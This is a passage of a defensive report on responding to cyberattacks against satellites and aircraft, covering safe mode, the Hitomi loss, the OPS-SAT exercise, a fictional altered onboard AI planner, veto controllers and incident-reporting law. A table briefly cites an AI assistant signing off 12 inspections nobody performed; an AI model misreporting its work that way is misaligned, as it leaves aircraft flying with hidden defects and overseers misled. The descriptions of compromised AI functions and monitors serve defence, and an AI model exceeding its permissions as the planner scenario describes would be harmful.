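1. The fault software finds a value outside its limits, such as a low battery, a fast rotation or the sun in the wrong place. Operators can also order safe mode themselves.
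2. The spacecraft switches off its cameras and other payloads, and usually stops the stored list of commands, including any that an AI planner has added.
3. It keeps the receiver, a slow transmitter, the heaters and basic pointing control running, and turns its solar panels to the sun.
4. It sends short status messages and waits.
5. Operators pick up the signal, read the status data, look for the cause and switch the other systems back on in stages.

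Safe mode can therefore stop a suspect AI planner before anyone knows what is wrong with it, but it also takes the satellite out of service, perhaps for days. Hammadeh and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could disrupt a mission more than an attack would, and suggest a gradual response. For example, if software that handles commands shows signs of an intrusion, the computer first ends that program, restarts it from a clean state and records the event. It enters safe mode only if the problem keeps recurring.

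### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite that took years of international work, broke up in an accident on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. This account follows the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Investigators had no data from the satellite's last half hour, so they reconstructed parts of the accident by simulation.

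Hitomi normally determined its orientation with two instruments. A gyroscope unit measured rotation continuously but with a small error, which a star tracker corrected using the positions of stars. The satellite turned or held still by changing the speed of heavy spinning wheels inside it. It needed its thrusters to control its orientation only in an emergency.

| Japan time, 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
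| 03:13 | Contact with the main ground station ends while the satellite is turning towards a new target |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker starts working, then drops out, and leaves the software with a false rotation of 21.7 degrees an hour |
| 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 | During three passes over foreign stations, data show the satellite pointing the wrong way |
| 10:04 | The last pass ends, with the wheels close to their limit |
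| 10:06 to 10:10 (estimate) | Safe mode using thrusters begins |
| About 10:37 (estimate) | The satellite breaks up |
| 16:40 | A foreign station receives no signal |

The satellite was not rotating until its wheels turned it to cancel a rotation that existed only in the software. The star tracker recovered about four minutes later and could have corrected the mistake, but by then its reading differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. JAXA had set the software to reject the star tracker's readings in that case because they were sometimes noisy.

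A sun sensor could also have revealed the error, but the project had decided not to use it for this check because its field of view was too narrow and it might have triggered needless safe modes that interrupted observations. Instead, the software checked the sun's direction against its own false estimate. According to JAXA, an independent sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered a gentler safe mode, which used the wheels and reset the estimate.

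Ground staff could have noticed the problem during three passes over foreign stations, but the stations were only measuring the satellite's distance, and nobody acted on the warning signs in the data. Meanwhile the wheels kept storing momentum. When they reached their limit, the satellite switched to the safe mode that used thrusters. This mode was supposed to stop the rotation, search for the sun and then keep the satellite turning slowly with its panels facing the sun.

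The thruster settings were wrong. Hitomi had extended a long boom in orbit, which changed its balance, so a support company had calculated new settings on 25 February. One software tool produced negative numbers, and the operator had to make them positive before typing them into the next tool. The operator had never done this task and didn't know about the step, which no manual covered. The company did not check the result on its simulator, and JAXA, unaware of the omission, had the settings sent to the satellite on 28 February.

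A simplified example in the report shows why a sign error was so destructive. Suppose the software has to turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, which requires thrusters 2 and 4 to fire for 100 seconds each.

| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Times with the wrong sign | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
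| After a fuel-saving step subtracts the lowest value from all four | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction, so a command to slow the spin made it faster, and the software responded with more of the same command. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. Both panels probably broke at their bases. JAXA had hoped to restore contact because it thought it had received three signals from the satellite after the break-up. The signals turned out to come from elsewhere, and JAXA ended the recovery effort on 28 April.

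The wrong settings had been on board for four weeks without causing trouble because normal operation never used them. An attacker's changes to safe-mode settings would be just as hard to notice until the satellite entered safe mode. Operators should therefore test these settings on a simulator after every change, and read them back from the spacecraft before ordering safe mode in response to an attack.

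### Safe mode when there is an attacker

Safe mode keeps the command receiver on so that operators can regain control, but this also lets an attacker with a valid command key keep sending commands. *Using fault management system against you*, from The Aerospace Corporation (an American non-profit that does research for government space programmes), warns that many designs also relax some checks on incoming commands in safe mode and send less data to the ground. Switching to safe mode could therefore make it harder for the operator to see what the attacker is doing.

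If the attacker has altered the safe-mode software, entering safe mode runs the attacker's version. Planta and colleagues consider it almost impossible to reset a satellite component after a compromise, because engineers built the usual recovery mechanisms to deal with faults. None of the communication modules they examined had a fallback that could withstand deliberate manipulation. They estimate that at least 28 satellites in orbit are open to hostile takeover, based on public radio data rather than attacks on those satellites.

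The Aerospace Corporation proposes a "cyber-safe mode" that differs from ordinary safe mode. The spacecraft boots into this mode from an operator-verified copy of its software, kept in memory that hardware protects from changes. Encryption and command authentication stay on. The spacecraft accepts a hazardous command only if other conditions hold, so it might refuse an engine burn while it is rotating. The corporation's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* adds that the security mechanisms must not fall back to an insecure setting when power drops, which may well happen in an emergency.

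A disadvantage of protected memory is that nobody can repair the software stored in it. Hitomi, for example, needed new thruster settings after its boom extended, so a copy fixed before launch with only the original settings would have been out of date. The designer can partly solve this by storing settings for each planned configuration before launch. JAXA similarly concluded that operators should normally use settings that engineers verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator before sending them.

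An older requirement in The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* calls for a spacecraft to return from cyber-safe mode to mission operations within 20 minutes. That might be reasonable once the threat is gone, but if the threat is an altered AI planner and the next ground-station pass is an hour away, an automatic return could restart the planner before anyone has examined it. In that case, the spacecraft should resume its other work and leave the planner off.

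These are requirements for designers to adopt, and they don't show how well a cyber-safe mode works in orbit. Research on suitable software has begun. *Holding the High Ground* (Skowyra, Mergendahl and Khazan, 2023) describes a prototype of satellite software with security and recoverability as main design goals, alongside performance.

### What the OPS-SAT exercise found

Thales (2023) called its attack on OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, the first exercise of its kind in the world. OPS-SAT let outside teams run experimental software in orbit. According to ESA, the Thales team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, and later used that weakness to reach a normally restricted control layer. From there, the team replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its normal direction.

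ESA then recovered the satellite and returned its software to an earlier safe state. The attack had stayed in temporary memory, and a complete reset of that memory removed it. This doesn't show that a reset would remove an attacker who had changed permanent storage or the safe-mode software.

The conditions also favoured both sides, since the attackers had inside information and could practise on an identical satellite on the ground, while ESA knew the attack was coming and kept control throughout. No other ESA satellite lets outside teams run their own software in this way. The most important finding for AI functions is that software with permission to run as a guest gained control over pointing. If a satellite operator installs an AI planner from a supplier, the planner may be able to reach more than its permissions formally allow.

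### A burn in 40 minutes and a contact in 60

A fictional satellite circles the Earth every 96 minutes, and an onboard AI planner schedules its manoeuvres. At 14:00, just after a pass, the operator learns that someone has altered the planner. Data from that pass show that an engine burn is scheduled for 14:40, which would change the satellite's speed by one metre a second. The next contact is at 15:00, 20 minutes after the burn.

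The operator can try to borrow another ground station or a relay satellite. Let *b* be the minutes until the burn, *c* the minutes until the first available contact, and *s* the minutes needed to establish the link, send the command and have the spacecraft carry it out. The ground can stop the burn only if

*c* + *s* < *b*

If *s* is five minutes, the operator needs a contact before 14:35. If no station can provide one, ground staff cannot stop the burn, however quickly they decide. The protection has to be on board already, as with the aircraft at 600 feet.

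Kaczmarek recommends clear operating limits for autonomous systems, independent monitors and a reliable way for people to override them. For this satellite, the designer could put a small separate controller between the planner and the engine, as in the monitor-and-fallback arrangements described earlier. The controller can refuse a burn but cannot start one. Its rules might be these:

- The planner may change the satellite's speed by at most 0.1 metres a second per day without approval from the ground.
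- A larger burn needs an approval that names its time, direction and size, and expires if the burn doesn't take place.
- The controller refuses any burn that would bring the satellite too close to an object on a list that the ground updates.
- Nobody can change the limits with an ordinary command.

The controller would refuse the burn at 14:40, and the operator would find the refusal in the status data at 15:00. The limit applies to the whole day because an attacker could otherwise split a large burn into ten small ones. The last rule matters because satellites commonly give every accepted command equal authority, as Planta and colleagues note. Without that rule, an attacker who could send one command could raise the limit with another.

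A veto can also cause harm. If the burn at 14:40 were a genuine manoeuvre to avoid a collision at 15:10, refusing it could destroy the satellite. The daily allowance of 0.1 metres a second permits small avoidance manoeuvres if the planner starts them early enough. It could also let an attacker steer towards a nearby satellite, which is why the list of objects is needed. The list becomes less accurate with age, so an operator that hasn't updated it for several days should lower the allowance.

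The veto also has to let safe mode use the thrusters. Closing every fuel valve would stop a malicious burn but might leave the satellite tumbling. A better rule, which might have saved Hitomi, would let safe mode fire the small pointing thrusters in short bursts and stop them if the rotation increases.

### Changing keys without locking out the operator

A satellite uses secret keys to check that commands come from its operator. If an attacker may have copied a key, the operator has to replace it, but a mistake in doing so could make the satellite reject all commands, including the operator's.

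*Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, in which a satellite whose encryption equipment has failed can no longer read the command to stop using encryption. Two solutions are common. One is a timer that switches the satellite to an unprotected or less protected mode if no valid command arrives for a long time. The timer is hard to abuse because regular commands keep resetting it, but the satellite may be lost before it runs out. The other is an emergency command that works at once without any proof of who sent it, so an attacker who discovers it could use it too.

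Huang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the satellite accepts the unprotected emergency command and reports it to the ground, but waits for a period *M* before acting on it. If the command didn't come from the operator, the operator sends a cancellation. Setting *M* to zero makes this the same as the immediate emergency command, while a long *M* makes it behave like the timer.

The right value of *M* depends on the contact schedule. Let *G* be the longest gap between contacts, *R* the time the operator needs to recognise and cancel a forged request, and *S* the time the satellite can survive without commands. The operator needs

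*G* + *R* < *M* < *S*

If *G* is 100 minutes and *R* is 10, *M* must be longer than 110 minutes, or 210 minutes to allow for one missed pass. If the satellite can survive for 12 hours, a delay of four hours would meet both conditions. If a spacecraft could survive for only 90 minutes, no value of *M* would work, and it would need more ground stations or a different emergency method.

The proposal assumes that forging a message to a satellite is easier than blocking the real ones. That is plausible for an outsider with a radio, but an intruder inside the control centre could hide the satellite's report from the staff, and one who had stolen the current keys might cancel the operator's own emergency request. Huang and colleagues also had constellations in mind, in which satellites relay messages for each other and gaps in contact are short.

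Letting several onboard functions share their spare encryption units would also make lock-out less likely. In a simulation with three functions and six units, sharing raised the probability that all three functions still worked by up to 23 percentage points, with the largest gain at about four and a half years.

This work deals with broken equipment, and a stolen key needs a different procedure. An operator could replace one in these steps:

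1. Generate the new key on a computer that has never been on the suspect network.
2. At the start of a pass, load the new key into a spare slot, protected by a separate master key. The old key stays active.
3. Send a harmless command with the new key and check the satellite's reply.
4. Switch to the new key and make the satellite reject the old one.
5. If no valid command arrives with the new key within four hours, the satellite switches to a reserve key that engineers stored before launch. It never goes back to the stolen one.

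The operator should complete the first four steps in one pass, because an attacker who still has a working key could interfere between passes. If the attacker may also have the master key, the operator should start with a reserve key instead. Reserve keys are limited, and an attacker who can jam the radio for four hours could force the satellite to use one up. An operator with many satellites should change the keys on one first and command it through a second ground station before changing the keys on the others.

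The ground station has to be free of compromise before any of these steps begin. Planta and colleagues found a flaw that could expose keys held at ground stations, and new keys stored at an affected station would be exposed in the same way. Moving to another station may not help if it uses equipment from the same vendor, because vendors often sell matching units for the satellite and the ground, and both units can share a weakness.

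### The order of work

The operator of the fictional satellite has an hour before the next contact and then perhaps ten minutes with the satellite. A reasonable plan would be:

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 to 14:15 | Security team, with the flight director's consent | Block the suspect accounts and move commanding to a clean computer and ground station |
| 14:05 to 14:15 | Orbit specialists | Warn other operators of the possible burn |
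| 14:15 to 14:55 | Flight controllers and security team | Prepare the commands and test them on a copy of the satellite |
| 15:00 to 15:02 | Flight controllers | Read the status data and find out whether the burn took place |
| 15:02 to 15:03 | Flight director | Suspend the planner and delete its stored manoeuvres |
| 15:03 to 15:08 | Security team and flight controllers | Replace the command key |
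| 15:08 to 15:10 | Flight controllers | Confirm power, temperature and pointing |

During the pass, the team should turn off the planner before changing the key, because a failed key change could end the contact with another burn still waiting. In the few minutes before the key changes, the attacker might use the old one to restart the planner, so the team should check at the end of the pass that the planner is still off.

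An imminent burn can also change the first step. If a contact becomes available at 14:30, the flight director should send the cancellation through whatever station can reach the satellite, even one that the security team hasn't finished checking. A cancellation reveals little to an eavesdropper, and operators can usually reschedule the burn. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a burn that keeps a spacecraft from hitting a planet or missing its orbit.

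If the team suspects an attack but power, temperature and pointing are normal, it should suspend only the planner rather than order safe mode. This removes the immediate danger and keeps the full flow of data to the ground. Safe mode is better if the satellite is losing power or control, or if the team can't tell which of the satellite's programs the attacker has changed. Even then, someone should first compare the safe-mode software and settings with a trusted copy.

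Ground operators can assist the response but shouldn't be its slowest part. Hammadeh and colleagues observe that an alarm within one second achieves little if people take several hours to respond. They suggest that a well-prepared operator could return the main computer to a verified version of its software within a single pass. To do this, the team needs to have that version on board and the commands ready before the satellite rises above the horizon.

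### Warning other operators of a collision risk

Satellite operators avoid collisions by predicting where their satellites and other objects will be. An unexpected burn makes those predictions wrong. For a satellite in a nearly circular orbit, a burn along its direction of travel moves it away from its predicted position by roughly

distance = 3 × Δ*v* × *t*

where Δ*v* is the change in speed and *t* is the time since the burn, measured over whole orbits. With a change of one metre a second and an orbit of 96 minutes (5,760 seconds), the satellite is about 17 kilometres from its predicted position after one orbit. After a day, or 15 orbits, the distance is about 260 kilometres. A warning that waits until investigators have confirmed the attack could therefore be useless.

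At 14:05 the operator doesn't know whether the onboard controller will stop the burn. The operator should send two predicted orbits, one with the burn and one without, to collision-screening services and directly to any operator whose satellite will pass nearby. The message should also give the satellite's last trusted position, the time of the next contact, whether the satellite can still manoeuvre and a phone number that someone will answer. Recipients can use this information without knowing how the attacker got in.

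If two operators both manoeuvre to avoid a collision, they can steer their satellites into each other. If the fictional operator has lost control of its satellite, it should tell the other operator, who can then plan to be the only one manoeuvring. If it still has control, the two should agree on who manoeuvres. Kaczmarek mentions the danger of a compromised AI carrying out a wrong avoidance manoeuvre, which is most likely to cause damage when the neighbouring satellite is also manoeuvring.

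Someone impersonating the operator could send a false warning that tricks a competitor into wasting fuel or moving towards a third satellite. Before making a large manoeuvre, the recipient should confirm the warning by calling a number it already has. It can also check the warning against radar tracking after the burn was due. The operator should send a correction at 15:00 even if the burn never took place, because others may otherwise keep planning around the wrong orbit.

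### What the published guidance covers

No single document covers this whole response. NIST's IR 8401, from 2022, applies its Cybersecurity Framework to the ground segment, meaning the control centres and stations that command satellites. It helps secure the command path but doesn't set requirements for the spacecraft's own safe mode. NASA's protection standard for its missions, NASA-STD-1006, deals more directly with weak emergency access. It requires missions to protect the command link and, if the main link is encrypted, to at least authenticate commands on any backup link.

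The Aerospace Corporation's requirements for a cyber-safe mode are part of SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), a catalogue of ways to attack a spacecraft, matched with defences. According to New Space Economy's *SPARTA Countermeasures* (2026), version 3.2 was released on 11 March 2026 and has 90 numbered countermeasures. A small operator can't adopt all of them, and ExecutiveGov reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has helped publish a method for prioritising them and a set of behavioural signs of an attack.

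SPARTA also recommends including cyberattacks in mission rehearsals. For an operator with an AI planner, the most useful rehearsal may be one where the attack begins just after a pass, when the flight team can't command the satellite for the next hour. This would quickly show whether anyone on the team knows the onboard limits.

### Vehicles with people on board

A crewed spacecraft can't turn off as many systems in safe mode as a satellite can. It has to keep the cabin's pressure, oxygen and temperature within limits and remove carbon dioxide. Its fans also have to run, because warm air doesn't rise in weightlessness and exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping person's face. If a life-support controller shares a computer with a suspect AI function, shutting down the computer could be more dangerous than the compromise.

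A crewed spacecraft also has a fallback that a satellite lacks, because astronauts can disconnect a planner without waiting for a ground-station pass if they have a switch and instruments that don't depend on the suspect computer. The operator should agree in advance on what the crew may do while out of contact. The flight director's powers described earlier suit an uncrewed vehicle, but a commander who can't reach the ground needs authority to stop a burn, take manual control or move the crew into a return vehicle.

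Docking leaves the least time to contain a compromise. If an AI function is guiding a cargo vehicle towards a crewed station at 0.1 metres a second from 30 metres away, the two will touch in 300 seconds. Disconnecting the function and its thrusters won't stop the vehicle, which will keep drifting towards the station at the same speed. To contain the compromise, something other than the AI function has to back the vehicle away along a path that engineers have checked beforehand.

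Both the station's crew and an independent monitor on the cargo vehicle should be able to order that retreat. If the crew needs 60 seconds to recognise a problem and the vehicle needs 40 seconds to stop and start backing away, the crew has 200 seconds to spare at 30 metres. At ten metres, the vehicle would make contact in 100 seconds, leaving no time to spare. The vehicle should therefore stop at a fixed distance, well outside ten metres, and wait for permission to continue. A security warning during the approach should cancel that permission until the flight teams of both vehicles agree to restore it.

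## Notifying regulators, manufacturers and other operators

A satellite operator that can't stop a burn warns operators of nearby satellites at once because a late warning is of no use to them. An airline has similar reasons to notify others quickly. Other airlines may have the same suspect software release, only the design approval holder can confirm what the approved design allows without that release, and a regulator can reach operators that the airline doesn't know about. Some of these notices also have legal deadlines.

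### The Part-IS sequence

Under point IS.I.OR.230 of Part-IS, an airline must report any information security incident or vulnerability that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. It does so in three steps:

1. It sends a notification as soon as it knows of the condition.
2. It sends a report as soon as possible and within 72 hours of knowing, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. The report follows the authority's form and contains all the relevant information the airline has.
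3. It sends a follow-up report on what it has done or will do to recover and to prevent similar incidents. This is due once the airline has identified those actions, so it has no fixed date.

All three go to the competent authority, which for an EU airline is normally the national aviation authority that certified it. If the problem affects an aircraft or one of its parts, they also go to the design approval holder. If it affects another system the airline uses, such as flight-planning software, they go to the organisation that designed that system. A company with several approvals reports to the authority for each approval that the incident affects.

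The 72-hour limit applies to the written report and doesn't allow the airline to delay the first notice. When a hazard is immediate and particularly significant, EASA expects the airline to immediately give the authority whatever details are available by the fastest means, which in practice is a telephone call.

The 72-hour period runs from when the condition "has been known to the organisation", but the rule doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. At the fictional airline, the supplier's message arrives at 14:00, an analyst reads it at 14:06 and the supplier confirms it at 14:09. An airline should assume that the period begins when the message arrives. Nine minutes hardly matter, but if a message sat in an inbox all weekend, most of the 72 hours would have passed before anyone read it.

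The deadline also doesn't limit how long a supplier can wait before telling the airline. If the supplier had discovered the break-in six weeks earlier and kept quiet, the airline could still comply by reporting on Monday afternoon, even though its aircraft had been landing with a suspect model for six weeks. Only the supplier's contract, or a law that binds the supplier directly, can shorten that delay.

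### What counts as a significant risk

Airlines in the EU already report safety events under Regulation 376/2014, the law on occurrence reporting in civil aviation. EASA uses that law to explain what "significant risk" means in Part-IS. It means an unsafe condition, one that can result in an accident or a serious incident. A condition can qualify even if nobody was hurt and the aircraft operated normally.

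Besides incidents, airlines must report any vulnerability that poses a significant risk and that they have not yet adequately mitigated under an approved strategy. The next table applies these tests to events at the fictional airline. The answers are judgments, and an authority might disagree with some.

| Event | Reportable under point 230? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the supplier's signing server | Yes | An altered landing model could cause an accident, and nobody can rule out an alteration |
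| White markings beside a runway that shift the guidance by six metres | Probably, as a vulnerability | The markings were innocent, but an attacker could copy them |
| An AI assistant signs off 12 inspections that nobody has done | Probably | Aircraft could have flown with undiscovered defects |
| Ransomware on ticket-sales computers | Usually not | It causes cost and delay but no unsafe condition |

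Complying with one of the two laws doesn't exempt an airline from the other, but EASA doesn't want parallel reporting systems and allows an airline to meet both duties through one channel. An airline that reports an ordinary occurrence and later finds that deliberate electronic interference caused it should update the notification. The captain who reported the six-metre error therefore didn't need to know its cause before filing.

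The time limits in Regulation 376/2014 and Part-IS don't match exactly. Regulation 376/2014 gives an employee up to 72 hours to report a mandatory occurrence, and gives the organisation another 72 hours after it becomes aware. An airline that used both periods in full would take six days, which could breach Part-IS if the authority decided that the organisation knew as soon as its employee did.

### Other reporting duties

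An airline may have to report the same event under several other laws. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers essential services in many sectors, including air transport and some ground infrastructure for space. EASA's FAQ, *Information Security (Part-IS)*, explains that Part-IS does not replace NIS2. EASA has been working with the European Commission so that complying with Part-IS can count towards NIS2 compliance. Compliance with the EU's aviation security rules can also count towards Part-IS, but the organisation must still meet point 230 separately.

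| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-IS, point 230 | Possible significant risk to aviation safety | Competent authority, and the design approval holder or system designer | Notice at once, report within 72 hours, then a follow-up | Applies |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Occurrence that endangers, or could endanger, an aircraft or people | Competent authority | 72 hours | Applies |
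| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident affecting the operator's services | National cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after that | Applies through national laws, which differ |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases | Waits on high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
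| US accident notification, 49 CFR 830.5 | Accident or listed serious incident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Immediately | Applies |
| US design reports, 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturer determines that a defect has caused, or could cause, a listed hazard | FAA | 24 hours | Applies |
| US service difficulty reports, 14 CFR 121.703 | Airline finds a failure or defect that is on a list or may endanger flight | FAA | 96 hours after the end of the 24-hour reporting period | Applies |
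| US airport and airline security programmes | Cybersecurity incident | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 24 hours | In the programmes since 2022 |
| US critical infrastructure law, CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Not yet in effect |
| UK occurrence reporting | Much the same as Regulation 376/2014 | CAA | 72 hours | Applies |
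| UK NIS Regulations | Significant impact on an essential service | CAA and the Department for Transport | 72 hours | A bill of November 2025 provides for a first notice in 24 hours |
| US launch and re-entry licences, 14 CFR 450.173 | Mishap | FAA | Immediately for a death or serious injury, otherwise 24 hours | Applies |
| Proposed EU Space Act | Significant incident affecting a space operator | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Commission proposal of June 2025, for application from 2030 |

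Lawmakers were revising several of these rules in 2025 and 2026, so an operator should check each row against the current text before copying it into a procedure.

Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't apply to the landing model. The Act leaves aviation products to aviation law, and provides for future aviation rules to take its requirements into account. An airline could still use high-risk AI in an office, such as a system that allocates work to mechanics based on their past behaviour. A serious incident with that system would be reportable under the Act once the rules apply, but the report would go to an authority that may know little about aircraft.

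No single law in the table covers a compromised satellite the way Part-IS covers an aircraft. The American launch rule covers mishaps during licensed launches and re-entries, so it would not normally apply to a satellite already in orbit whose AI planner has been altered. NIS2 may apply to the ground stations, depending on who runs them and in which country.

### Who would hear about it in the United States

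American safety rules mostly require a report only after something has gone wrong with an aircraft. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or a listed event such as a flight control malfunction. At 14:00 on the fictional Monday nothing has malfunctioned, so the airline doesn't have to notify the NTSB. It might have to file a service difficulty report if it regards a possibly altered file as a defect, but it could reasonably wait until engineers find something.

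The cybersecurity rules apply earlier. The Transportation Security Administration's text for airports (TSA, 2022) requires operators to report incidents involving systems they are responsible for, including unauthorised access, to CISA. It also requires them to have a cybersecurity coordinator whom both agencies can reach at any hour. Aircraft operators that TSA regulates must also report incidents (TSA, 2023), within 24 hours according to the business aviation association NBAA (2022).

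It is less clear whether an airline has to tell CISA about a suspect landing model file on an aircraft. When TSA ordered further protective measures in March 2023, some in the industry assumed that such matters belonged to the FAA. According to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*, the agencies later clarified that TSA's requirement excludes resources connected to aircraft airworthiness. Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft in 2024. TSA's exclusion concerned protective measures, so it doesn't settle whether the airline has to report the file. A break-in at the airline's server that distributes the file would be a much clearer case.

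*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the FAA had defined its roles and responsibilities for aviation cybersecurity but TSA had not. It also noted no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, so no real case has tested how TSA and the FAA would divide reports of one. An American airline in the fictional case should phone the FAA even if no rule clearly requires it, because CISA can't decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

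CIRCIA, passed in 2022, will add a more general reporting duty. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that a serious impact on safety is one of the things that can make an incident reportable, and expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the rule was still under White House review on 11 November, and nobody outside government knew its final terms.

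Mascellino (2026) writes in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA until the CIRCIA mandate takes effect. This overlooks the reporting duty in TSA's security programmes, and an airline that relied on the article could miss a 24-hour deadline.

### The fictional case from Monday to Thursday

Suppose the fictional airline holds its certificate in an EU country, flies only within the EU and uses aircraft whose design approval holder is also in the EU. National law applies the NIS2 deadlines unchanged. The airline counts every period from 14:00 on Monday.

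| When | Notice | What the airline can truthfully say | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:15 | Telephone call to the aviation authority and the design approval holder | The supplier has confirmed a break-in at its signing server. Release 4.2 may be altered. It is on 26 aircraft, nine of which were airborne at 14:00, and dispatchers are warning crews | Whether the file is altered, and whether anyone was aiming at this airline |
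| Monday 17:00 | Update to both | All nine aircraft have landed. One used the model, and its crew noticed nothing unusual | Whether the file would behave the same way in other conditions |
| Tuesday 14:00 | NIS2 early warning to the national cyber response team | The airline suspects a malicious act at the supplier. Airlines in other countries may have the release | Whether the attacker also got into the airline's network |
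| Thursday 14:00 | Part-IS report and NIS2 notification | Engineers have copied the file from 20 of the 26 aircraft, and the copies are identical | Whether all 20 copies are genuine or all 20 are altered |
| Once the airline has chosen its actions | Part-IS follow-up report | What it has done, what it will do and by when | Whether these actions will prevent the next attack |
| One month after the NIS2 notification | NIS2 final report, or a progress report if the incident continues | The probable cause, the effects and the remedies | Whatever the investigation has not resolved |

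The break-in may not be a significant incident for the airline under NIS2, because it happened on someone else's computer. But the airline has grounded 17 aircraft, which seriously disrupts its service, and an early warning takes only a few minutes to send.

The 14:15 call must not delay the warnings to crews. The dispatchers and the operations controller are busy, so somebody else, such as the duty safety officer, should make the call. That person needs a short script and the telephone numbers of the authority and the design approval holder, including their night and weekend numbers.

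Wording matters most when the airline knows little. At 14:15, saying that it has "no evidence of tampering" would be accurate but misleading, because nobody has looked. Saying "nobody has examined the file yet" would inform the authority without falsely reassuring it. The airline could label each statement in a notice as confirmed, suspected or unchecked. In the Thursday report, it would label the finding that the 20 copies are identical as confirmed, and the file's authenticity as unchecked, because the supplier has not yet provided a trustworthy reference value.

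An operator needs to correct errors in its reports as soon as it finds them, without waiting for the next deadline. Suppose that on Wednesday the airline discovers release 4.2 on a 27th aircraft, which it had leased to another operator and left off its list. The airline needs to tell both the authority and the other operator immediately, because if it waited for Thursday's report, the other operator could fly with the suspect model for another day.

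### One report or several

The fictional airline sends seven notices to at least three recipients, and an American airline could send more. In *Aviation Cybersecurity Threats*, Reynolds (2024) testified for the trade association Airlines for America that airlines deal with the reporting frameworks of ten federal bodies, from the FAA to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The frameworks differ in their definitions, thresholds, deadlines and data protection. Reynolds argued that sending several reports takes staff away from the response and makes an airline more likely to break a rule by accident.

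Airlines have an interest in fewer duties, and the list of ten mixes mandatory, voluntary and proposed reporting, but federal auditors describe a similar pattern. GAO (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in June 2026, 80 of which contained reporting requirements. Most of these 80 shared a type of requirement with at least one other regulation, which the auditors thought could lead to duplication. The count covers every sector, so it doesn't show how many reports one airline would send.

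Officials have accepted at least part of the argument. CIRCIA allows an exception for a company that has already reported to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement to share information with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

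A single report has disadvantages too. The aviation authority needs to know the aircraft type, the software version and what the crews are doing, while a cyber response team needs the attacker's network addresses, the accounts involved and copies of any malicious files. A form that asks for all of this takes longer to complete and gives each recipient sensitive details it doesn't need. If the report can only be filed through a website, the airline also needs a backup method for when its network is down or an attacker may be reading what staff type.

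Switzerland, which applies EU aviation rules by agreement, has kept two reporting channels. *Update on Part-IS* (Schnyder, 2026), a set of slides from the Swiss aviation regulator, directs reports of cyber incidents that affect safety to both ECCAIRS, the European system for occurrence reports, and the Cyber Hub of the national cybersecurity centre. Reports of incidents that matter only for security go to the Cyber Hub alone. A reporter can tick an option in the Cyber Hub to notify the aviation regulator automatically, and one message there can satisfy several cybersecurity rules. The slides advise against including confidential or personal data.

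This arrangement gives safety staff and security staff the reports they are used to handling, but someone at the airline must decide within hours whether an incident affects safety. When in doubt, the airline should use both channels, because a missing safety report may leave other aircraft at risk, while an unnecessary one wastes only a little time. The slides describe the intended process but give no data on how well it works. By 27 April 2026, the regulator had received 68 manuals describing how organisations comply with Part-IS and had approved ten, so many organisations probably had little experience with it.

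An airline can avoid most of the extra work by keeping one record of the facts and drawing every report from it. If five reports would take an hour each to write from scratch, but the shared record takes an hour and each extract ten minutes, the total falls from five hours to under two. The reports are also less likely to contradict each other. Every extract should carry the time and version number of the record, so that an authority that reads "26 aircraft" in one report and "27" in another can see which figure is newer.

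### Sharing a warning without helping attackers

Safety reporting depends on openness. When an airline passes on an error that its crew reported, other airlines can avoid the same accident. Security staff usually keep a weakness secret until it is repaired, because attackers could use a description of it. Withholding a warning about a weakness in an aircraft can leave other crews in danger, but publishing every detail can help a second attacker target them.

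People who need to act rarely need to know how the attack works, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A one-sentence warning can be enough for a crew to land without the model. Another airline needs the release number, the possible effect and the interim action. Only the supplier, the design approval holder and the investigators need the technical details. Security teams already grade information with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels tell recipients how widely they may share a message. "Red" limits it to the people who receive it, "amber" to those who need it in their organisation (and sometimes its clients), and "green" to the wider community. "Clear" sets no limit.

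The fictional airline could grade its disclosures about release 4.2 like this:

| Audience | What it receives | What the airline withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, design approval holder and investigators (red) | The copied files, loading records and recordings of any errors | Nothing relevant, but personal data only where needed |
| Aviation authority and cyber response team (amber) | The facts, the affected fleet, the actions taken and the open questions | Passwords, keys and working examples of an attack |
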